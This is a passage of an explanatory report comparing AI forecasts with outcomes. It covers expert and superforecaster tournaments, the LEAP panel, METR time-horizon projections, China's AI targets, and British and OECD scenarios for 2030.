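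Grace, one of the study's critics, found that its comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, not whether the person was an expert. They acknowledged the error. Their finding about the most common distance didn't depend on that column.

Another weakness of the collection is that it includes only people who chose to make a prediction. People who expect human-level AI in 20 years have more reason to write a book about it than people who expect it in 200, who may never mention a date. Grace's surveys reduce this problem because they went to everyone who published at certain conferences, and their predicted dates are mostly more than 15 to 25 years away.

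The distance to the forecast date has also changed between surveys. The even-odds date for all tasks was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022, so the calendar date had barely moved. By October 2023 it was 24 years away. Researchers had moved the date 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out.

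## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

AI100's 2016 panel wrote that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace" but gave no date or quantity, so people can still disagree about whether the forecast has come true. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score forecasts, asked more precisely what share of American rideshare trips, such as Uber rides, would be in self-driving cars by the end of 2030. The share was 0.27% in late 2024. The median forecast was 20% among AI experts, 12% among the public, and 8% among superforecasters, who are people selected for their accurate records in earlier forecasting contests.

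Waymo gives about three times as many rides now as it did in late 2024, so the share is probably just under 1%. If its rides kept doubling every 19 months, the share would be about 5% at the end of 2030, which is closest to the superforecasters' answer. To reach the experts' 20%, rides would have to double about every 11 months.

A forecasting tournament consists entirely of questions like this, with exact wording and numerical answers, so forecasters can't hedge with "could" or "promises to". But the organisers have to think of the questions, and a development they don't ask about won't affect anyone's score.

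### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions related to threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Most superforecasters had finished a year in the top 2% of a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran in the 2010s, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

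This tournament rewarded open argument, which RAND's Delphi panels had discouraged. Participants went through four stages and earned credit for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They could change their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. Four of these were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, based on figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

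| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecaster who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.95 for it, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, which is only slightly better.

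By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

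In all six cases the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Different experts answered the climate questions, but the pattern suggests that the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, whether or not it happens.

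Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant would have done at least as well by predicting no change or by extending the current trend. These simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

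### Four surprises or one

If the four AI results had been independent of one another, four misses in the same direction would be overwhelming evidence against the superforecasters. Their probabilities would multiply to a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts.

But the results were not independent, because better language models raised the scores on all four tests. At the other extreme, if the four could only succeed or fail together, the chance of all four would be about the same as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The right figure is somewhere in between, so the AI questions are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, which makes them weaker evidence about who will forecast AI better next time.

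Short-term accuracy did not show whose views on long-term dangers deserved more trust, which the organisers had also hoped to learn. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

More questions resolve in 2030. For one, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Superforecasters said 1% and experts 9%. Naming a single judge makes it clear how the question will be resolved, but it also means participants were partly forecasting what Bostrom would say.

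### A panel that answers every month

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members roughly once a month for three years. At its public launch, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

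Each round of LEAP's questions, called a wave, has its own subject. The first three covered general AI progress, AI in science, and AI adoption. Not every panelist answers every wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

LEAP questions the same panel repeatedly, so it can show whether people have changed their minds. This is harder to tell from Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers because the respondents differ each time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP panelists judged how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to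 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups.

The experts' professional backgrounds seem to affect their forecasts less than one might expect. The organisers compared the forecasts of economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

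The first waves included these forecasts for 2030:

| Measure | Starting point | Median expert forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% in November 2024 | 18% |
| Share of American electricity that goes to training and running AI | Not given | 7% |
| Share of adults who use AI for companionship or emotional support at least once a day | 6% in 2025 | 15% |

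All three are about deployment rather than capability. The companionship figure comes from a survey, so it could rise simply because people become less embarrassed to admit the habit.

### Forecasting METR's time horizon

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about a measure of capability from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR gives AI models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same ones. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which has roughly the form

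P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The number k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which P equals 0.8. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

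The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

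By December these forecasts were almost certainly much too low. METR updated its tests on 20 November in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

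Finishing such tasks some of the time is easier than finishing 80% of them, but METR has found similar trends at both success rates. At that pace, the 80% horizon would have grown from about 3 hours in May to about 12 in early December. Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panelist, had more cautiously forecast 6 hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought this was on track (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Both figures are well above 3.4 hours.

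The experts' longer forecast is stranger, because their medians imply that progress would slow sharply as soon as 2026 ended. The median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030. Superforecasters were more aggressive for once and said 2028, while the public said 2037. On the experts' medians, the horizon would double about every seven months from April's figure to reach 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, then only about once every three years to reach 8 hours in 2030. Even if it had doubled only once a year from May 2026, it would pass 8 hours in autumn 2027.

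A time horizon such as 3 hours 6 minutes is less exact than it looks. METR's human times come from a limited number of attempts, and some are only estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single measurement.

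Equal steps on the scale also don't always mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Even people who know the measure well have trouble forecasting it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who later joined METR, forecast that the 50% horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later she thought this was much too low, because METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours. But the plausible range for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because METR's tests had too few long tasks to measure the best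 models precisely.

### A vote share mistaken for a probability

LEAP's first wave included scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The organisers asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

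The original report presented the 23% as the probability that experts gave to the rapid scenario. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed that the organisers had not asked for this, and the blogger titotal explained the error at length. A share of votes is different from a probability, since a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

For example, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote share for "rapid" is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%, more than twice the probability she gives it. An expert with a very different view of AI could give the same answer if he also had different expectations of the panel.

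The organisers had a good reason for asking about votes. Nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid", but the organisers can count how many panelists say it was and score the forecasts against that number. However, titotal suggested also asking each person for their own probability, which would have shown what the experts believed even though nobody could score the answers.

The institute corrected the report in November 2025. It couldn't correct the answers, because nobody knows how many panelists answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. The error affected only one of 18 questions, but that question came closest to measuring how fast panelists expected AI to advance overall. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported the answer as the odds that experts gave to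 technology leaders' timeline.

The range of scenarios was another problem. Even the slow one included robots in some homes that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, so a panelist who expected less than that had no scenario to choose.

By spring 2026 the institute was asking about AGI more clearly. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question was still about a vote, but the answer was now a probability.

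### Good on benchmarks, poor on revenue

Most of LEAP's questions are about years still to come, but Epoch AI has checked an earlier set of forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI developments for the end of that year in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains such developments. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was more bullish than a typical group of experts.

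| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (1 = human experts' standard) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
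| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and their only large benchmark error was on Cybench. Some had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they might suggest that a model was dangerous.

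The biggest surprise was revenue, which was nearly double the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the correct total for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. The outdated number probably acted as an anchor, and it can explain about half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

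The survey also shows that a carefully written question can fail. Forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of AI persuasion risk from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks, so the question never got an answer.

### Experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders

In October 2026 Todd compared the main groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that things leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

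His comparison includes his own forecasts for LEAP, which were more aggressive than most. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total passed $100 billion in July.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, also set its revenue figure too low. It put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, events moved only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

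Todd traces his errors to two habits. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low test scores. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be closer to success than it looks.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In Grace's fourth survey of AI researchers, from December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, but formally validating the result could take several years. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, and Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. If the solution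 holds up, LEAP's forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.16 and Todd's gets a poor 0.86, even though one person could easily have made both forecasts. Forecasters who are badly wrong about timing can still score well if the deadline is far enough away.

Todd's ranking of the groups is less certain than his finding that most of them underestimated the pace of progress. He covered 18 months of unusually fast progress, which would make people who habitually expect rapid progress look more accurate than they usually are. In the 2022 tournament, the same habit made the experts' climate forecasts worse.

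Company leaders are also hard to score, because they seldom give probabilities or say what would make their forecasts correct. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, but he gave no test for this. Executives were much less accurate about self-driving cars than about language models, as Rodney Brooks's list of their failed promises shows. They may have been nearly right about language models more because the technology improved quickly than because they are good at forecasting in general.

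### From test scores to ordinary work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and software can check the answers. Most jobs, by contrast, involve other people, knowledge of earlier decisions, and results that are hard to grade. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer with little background could do in two hours, which may be much less than an experienced colleague could do.

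In November METR added some tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The gap may be very large even in software and research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected METR horizons with data on how AI performs in OpenAI's and Google's own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because he used horizons estimated from other test scores rather than METR's direct measurements, and the companies may time their tasks differently. But a gap that large is unlikely to come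 from differences in measurement alone.

LEAP's question about work hours is a better guide to deployment. According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work hours by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. If the share keeps rising by as many percentage points a year as it has since late 2024, it will be about 13% at the end of 2030, and if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will be about 26%. The experts' forecast of 18% is between these figures, so it is on course.

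## Government targets and scenarios for 2030

Governments have to plan for 2030 even though good forecasters disagree widely about it. China has set targets for the size of its AI industry and for how widely people use AI. Britain and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have published scenarios for several possible futures without saying which is most likely.

### China's targets

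China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. For each of three target years, the plan set a general aim and sizes for the "core" AI industry and for related industries.

| Year | Aim | Core industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's leading countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
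| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Be the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

The plan's monetary targets are hard to check because it has no accounting rule for which sales are "core". For 2020, the consultancy iResearch counted about 150 billion yuan in core sales, which only just met the target. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, counted about twice as much. iResearch put related industries at less than 600 billion yuan, well short of the trillion-yuan target.

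By the government's own count, China met its 2025 and 2030 targets for the core AI industry early. Officials put the industry's size at 500 billion yuan in 2022, above the 2025 target. In January 2026 the industry ministry put the 2025 figure at over 1.2 trillion yuan, above the 2030 target. But the ministry is also responsible for making the industry grow, so it is partly assessing its own performance.

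There is better outside evidence for the 2025 aim of leading in some technologies. According to the Government Office for Science, China has become the leader in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained system in January 2025. The 2030 aim is harder to judge, because the plan includes no criteria for identifying the world's main centre of innovation.

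Setting a target can help to achieve it, just as Lighthill's pessimism could have helped to shrink British AI. Within months of the plan, China's science ministry had chosen companies to lead particular fields, including Baidu for self-driving cars and Tencent for medical imaging, and provinces wrote AI plans of their own. However, a target can also raise the reported total without any real growth, because an official whose career depends on AI sales has a reason to classify an ordinary camera maker as an AI company. The published totals don't separate real growth from reclassification, and the AI industry also boomed after ChatGPT in countries with no such target.

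In August 2025 the State Council added a policy on deploying AI, called "AI Plus". It calls for the adoption rate of AI agents, smart devices and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but doesn't define what the rate is a share of, so the targets are too vague to judge. If it is a share of people, China was far below the targets, since its internet information centre had counted 515 million users of generative AI that June, or 36.5% of the population. If it is a share of devices, phone makers could meet much of the target by adding an assistant in a software update.

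### Britain's scenarios of 2023

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first scenarios for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. More than 70 experts contributed. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes five futures, from one in which AI disappoints investors to one in which a company launches a system it calls AGI.

The office left new British policy out of the scenarios so that civil servants could test their own ideas against each one. It also excluded mostly good futures, because most of the experts thought these would require government action. The five scenarios are therefore a poor guide to how likely trouble is, although readers could easily conclude from them that it is almost certain. Researchers showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, who found risks easier to imagine than benefits. GO-Science acknowledged that the scenarios had probably influenced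 this, though participants had been more worried than excited before they saw them.

Each scenario listed "turning points in 2025" that would lead to it, and these are the easiest part of the scenarios to check.

| Scenario | A turning point in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict cuts off a key chip maker's supplies, so open-source developers learn to use less computing power. | Conflict did not cut off supplies, but DeepSeek did train a strong model cheaply. |
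| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems. | Developers kept concentrating on general-purpose models. |
| AI "Wild West" | AI products from authoritarian states begin to sell around the world. | Chinese models spread widely. |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A new design eases fears about scaling, and AI drives a major medical breakthrough. | Models trained to reason brought rapid gains, but there was no comparable medical breakthrough. |
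| AI Disappoints | An "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis. | The largest technology companies' capital spending more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. |

None of the five scenarios came true in full. "Wild West" and "Knife's Edge" were the most accurate, while the main turning point in "AI Disappoints" had not happened by the end of 2025.

### The 2026 update

The office replaced the scenarios in June 2026. It kept the method but separated the effect on jobs from the level of adoption, since firms can use a lot of AI without laying off many workers. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, three of which appear here.

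| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Even at a capability score of 1, AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than it was in mid-2026, so the set has no scenario in which progress stalls. At a score of 3, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, and at 5 it outperforms experts at almost all mental work.

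### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD's scenarios include one in which AI progress stalls. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) draws on published research, interviews with nine experts, and trends up to October 2025. Its four main scenarios differ in how fast AI's capabilities improve. Each scores AI on nine abilities, with 5 meaning roughly human level. The paper also projects METR's 50% time horizon to mid-2030. This is the length of software task that AI completes half the time.

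| Scenario | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence | Software task length | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 2 | 2 | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | 3 | 2 | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | 4 | 3 | 24 days | The steady doubling of computer chips' power |
| Progress accelerates | 5 | 4 | Over a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

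The horizon had been doubling every seven months. The best model's horizon was 137 minutes, so if the trend continues, the horizon after t months is

h = 137 × 2^(t/7) minutes

There are 56 months between October 2025 and mid-2030, enough for eight doublings, which gives about 35,000 minutes, or 24 days. (In one passage the paper gives 217 minutes as the starting horizon, apparently a slip for 2 hours 17 minutes.)

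These are 24-hour days, and METR measures time spent working, so 24 days means about 584 hours of work, or nearly fifteen 40-hour weeks. The "2 days" in the slower scenario means six eight-hour working days.

In the slowing scenario each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in the accelerating scenario it takes 10% less time. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary", but it has a large effect. Doubling times of 7, 6.3, 5.7 months and so on add up to only 70 months, so under the formula AI would be able to complete infinitely long tasks by August 2031. They avoid this by giving no figures for tasks longer than a month, beyond which they think the measure stops being useful.

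The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. The closest it comes to a forecast is the nine experts' answers when interviewers asked what they expected by 2030. Those answers matched "slows" and "continues", but the experts had little confidence in them and considered a much wider range of outcomes plausible.

The British and OECD scenarios aren't fully independent. The British office thanks Hobbs among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on its update, and the two fastest scenarios describe robots in almost the same words. Agreement between the British and OECD scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

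### Which scenario fits December 2026?

In software, AI has already moved faster than in any of the OECD's four scenarios. By February 2026, when the paper came out, METR's estimate of the task length AI could handle had reached about 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science. That is three times the length in the "stalls" scenario for 2030, and even the bottom of METR's wide range, 5.3 hours, was above it.

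By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. The "continues" formula gives about 8 hours for that month and the "accelerates" formula about 9. METR has changed its tests in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but AI progress would have to slow a great deal to match either formula again. If the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would still reach the "continues" figure for 2030 in early 2029.

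Robots have not kept up and still fail at most household tasks. The OECD paper's main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at their current relative speeds, but the paper also describes eight variants. One of them, "Digital-Only AI", combines the problem-solving ability of the "continues" scenario with robots no better than those of 2024. This variant is the closest match to the evidence so far.

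The British scenarios fit less well. In the two slow scenarios, AI in 2030 supports scientists but still has limited ability to produce new insights. This limit was already doubtful for mathematics when the update came out, because an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture the month before. AI capability in late 2026 is therefore closer to the early stages of "Augmented Growth" or a faster scenario.

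Deployment still looks more like "Slow Burn". One in five EU firms used AI in 2025, and overall employment figures show no large job losses. In "Slow Burn", job losses mostly fall on the most junior workers or take the form of reduced hiring, which resembles what has happened to young software developers.

No British scenario combines high capability with low adoption; the three more capable futures all score at least 4 for adoption. The office lists this as a limitation, noting that it generally assumed better AI would be used more, although laws, habits or a shortage of computing power could prevent that. Firms have four years to catch up, so one of these scenarios may still fit by 2030. But the omission is serious, because capable systems can take a long time to spread, as driverless taxis and radiology software have.

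### Epoch AI's projection

Another way to plan for 2030 is to extend measured trends. Epoch AI did this in a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing at least fourfold a year. If that continued, the biggest training runs would reach about 10²⁹ operations by 2030, roughly 5,000 times the estimate for GPT-4's training. The chips for such a run would cost more than $100 billion and need gigawatts of power.

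Cost and power have grown more slowly than compute because chips keep improving. Hobbs and colleagues, using Epoch AI's data, report that the cost of compute for a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year and the power used rose 2.3-fold. They also cite an earlier Epoch AI estimate that a training run at the 2030 scale could need about 6 gigawatts, when all American data centres together were using about 20 gigawatts.

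A shortage of electricity could begin to slow this growth around 2030, and shortages of chips and data could do so at about the same time or slightly later. Investors might also refuse to pay for it before then, or better algorithms might make such large training runs unnecessary.

Epoch AI's expectations for capability already look too low. It suggested, for example, that by 2030 AI might help mathematicians turn a sketch of a proof into a formal one. Within about a year, AI was finding new proofs by itself. Better algorithms probably explain part of the gap, so even an accurate projection of how much computing power companies will buy can be a poor guide to what AI will be able to do.

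### Can a set of scenarios be wrong?

The British office argues that scenarios are useful when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. More data or calculation can't remove that kind of uncertainty, so a department should test its plans against several futures and look for actions that work in all of them. For example, the 2023 report found that every scenario looked better if more people in Britain knew how to use AI safely and effectively.

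Many decisions depend on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a retraining programme costs £1 billion and would save £5 billion if AI displaced workers on a large scale, but would achieve nothing otherwise. On average, it is worth the money only if the chance of large-scale displacement is above 20%. A minister who has only a set of scenarios without probabilities has to guess whether it is.

Britain's health department made this kind of judgement when it adapted the 2026 scenarios. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three scenarios with more capable AI. Recent evidence supports that choice, but it meant the department could not use the exercise to test its plans against slower progress.

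The office can reasonably defend giving its scenarios no probabilities, because they overlap and it expects the real future to include elements of each. It could still give probabilities for measurable parts of the scenarios, such as the share of British firms using AI in 2030. A panel like LEAP could estimate them.

The United Nations is unlikely to supply its own forecasts for 2030. Its scientific panel on AI, which issued a preliminary report in July 2026, is tasked with summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without prescribing policy. The panel can report other people's forecasts and assess the evidence for them, but its mandate doesn't require it to judge which future is most likely.

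A set of scenarios can fail by leaving out what does happen. Critics object that scenarios can't be wrong because none is presented as a prediction, but this is true only of each scenario taken alone. If AI had stopped improving in the summer of 2026, none of the British scenarios would have described 2030. If AI is extremely capable by then but few firms use it, the set will have left out the combination that mattered most.

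Dates also make scenarios easier to check. The 2023 lists of turning points let readers see, five years before the horizon year, which futures were becoming less likely. The 2026 update has no such lists, although some of its stories contain dates. In "Slow Burn", AI share prices fall sharply in 2028 and progress slows after that year.

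## Why panels expect too much of particular applications

Forecasters have often expected too much of household robots and driverless cars, and too little of software that writes, programs and proves theorems. The table compares the main cases. "Too early" means forecasters expected something sooner than it arrived.

| Forecast | Method | Horizon | Error on capability | Error on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
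| RAND automation panel, 1964 | Delphi, four rounds | Up to 50 years | Too early on translation and IQ tests | Too early on household robots, right on legal databases |
| Japan's surveys, from 1971 | Delphi, two rounds | About 30 years | Probably too late on life sciences | Too early on city traffic control, right on booking networks |
| Lighthill, 1973 | One outsider's review | About 25 years | Right on general-purpose AI, too pessimistic on speech and handwriting | Few forecasts |
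| AI100 panel, 2016 | Committee prose | 2030 | Too early on household robots, missed general-purpose models | Too early on driverless cars, virtual reality lessons and predictive policing |
| Grace's survey, 2016 | One-round survey | A date for each milestone | Too early on laundry and LEGO, decades too late on mathematics | Not asked |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Tournament with open argument | Up to 2100 | Too low on mathematics and language tests | Too high on carbon capture, which isn't AI |
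| European Commission, 2024 | Extended trend | 2030 | Not asked | Too low on firms' use of AI |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | One-round survey | End of 2025 | Close on most tests, too low on computer security | Too low on AI companies' revenue |
| LEAP, 2025–26 | Repeated survey | Mostly 2026 to 2040 | Too low on the length of software tasks | Slightly low on work hours in 2025 |

Forecasters have most consistently expected too much of machines that handle objects, predicting them too early in 1964 and again in 2016. Uses that depend on public bodies, such as traffic control and predictive policing, have also tended to fall behind the forecasts.

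Forecasts about language have erred in both directions. RAND's panel expected good translation decades too early, but since 2016 forecasters have mostly expected advances in language, mathematics and programming to come later than they did. They have also underestimated how quickly people and firms would take up software that needs little more than an account.

A good explanation therefore has to account for errors in both directions. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a date for laundry that was too early and dates for mathematics that were too late, so optimism alone can't explain their errors.

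### The experts who know most

Some of the best evidence that optimism rises with expertise comes from surveys about technology in general. Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002) analysed a German Delphi survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. The Austrian organisers asked 1,127 experts about nearly 300 innovations that might matter over the next 15 years, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Delphi Austria*. The seven fields included transport, lifelong learning and technology for the elderly, all of which AI100's panel later covered.

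Participants who rated their own knowledge higher were more optimistic. Among those with top ratings, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government. Tichy argued that top experts are more optimistic because they are personally involved and underestimate how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to adopt it.

The effect was stronger for organisational innovations, meaning new ways of arranging work rather than new devices. Participants as a whole had some doubts about whether such innovations were feasible, but the self-rated top experts were especially hopeful about them. Bringing AI into a hospital or school involves a lot of organisational change, because staff need new routines and someone has to take responsibility for mistakes.

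However, about eleven of the Austrian survey's 15 years remained when Tichy wrote, so he could compare experts with one another but couldn't yet compare most of their forecasts with what happened. The most knowledgeable people might have been optimistic because they were right. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' greater optimism made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

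What the experts know about also matters. Geoffrey Hinton knew as much about neural networks as anyone when he said that people should stop training radiologists, but he wasn't a radiologist. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when he made the forecast, according to Prospect. AI100's panel, which had considered hospitals as well as software, did much better. Experts who give themselves the highest rating for knowledge of "medical AI" may know about the algorithms, the hospitals or both.

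### Wanting it to happen

Desirability bias is the tendency to judge an event more likely, or closer, because one wants it to happen. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, found it in data from six Delphi studies. Participants rated desirable events as more probable than neutral ones and undesirable events as less probable. The bias shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear. Group feedback can correct one member's unusual hopes, but it helps much less when all the members hope for the same thing.

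Forecasters can be right to give a desirable event a higher probability. People spend money and effort on what they want, so a popular invention may be more likely to arrive than one nobody cares about. To measure the error, researchers would also need to know what happened.

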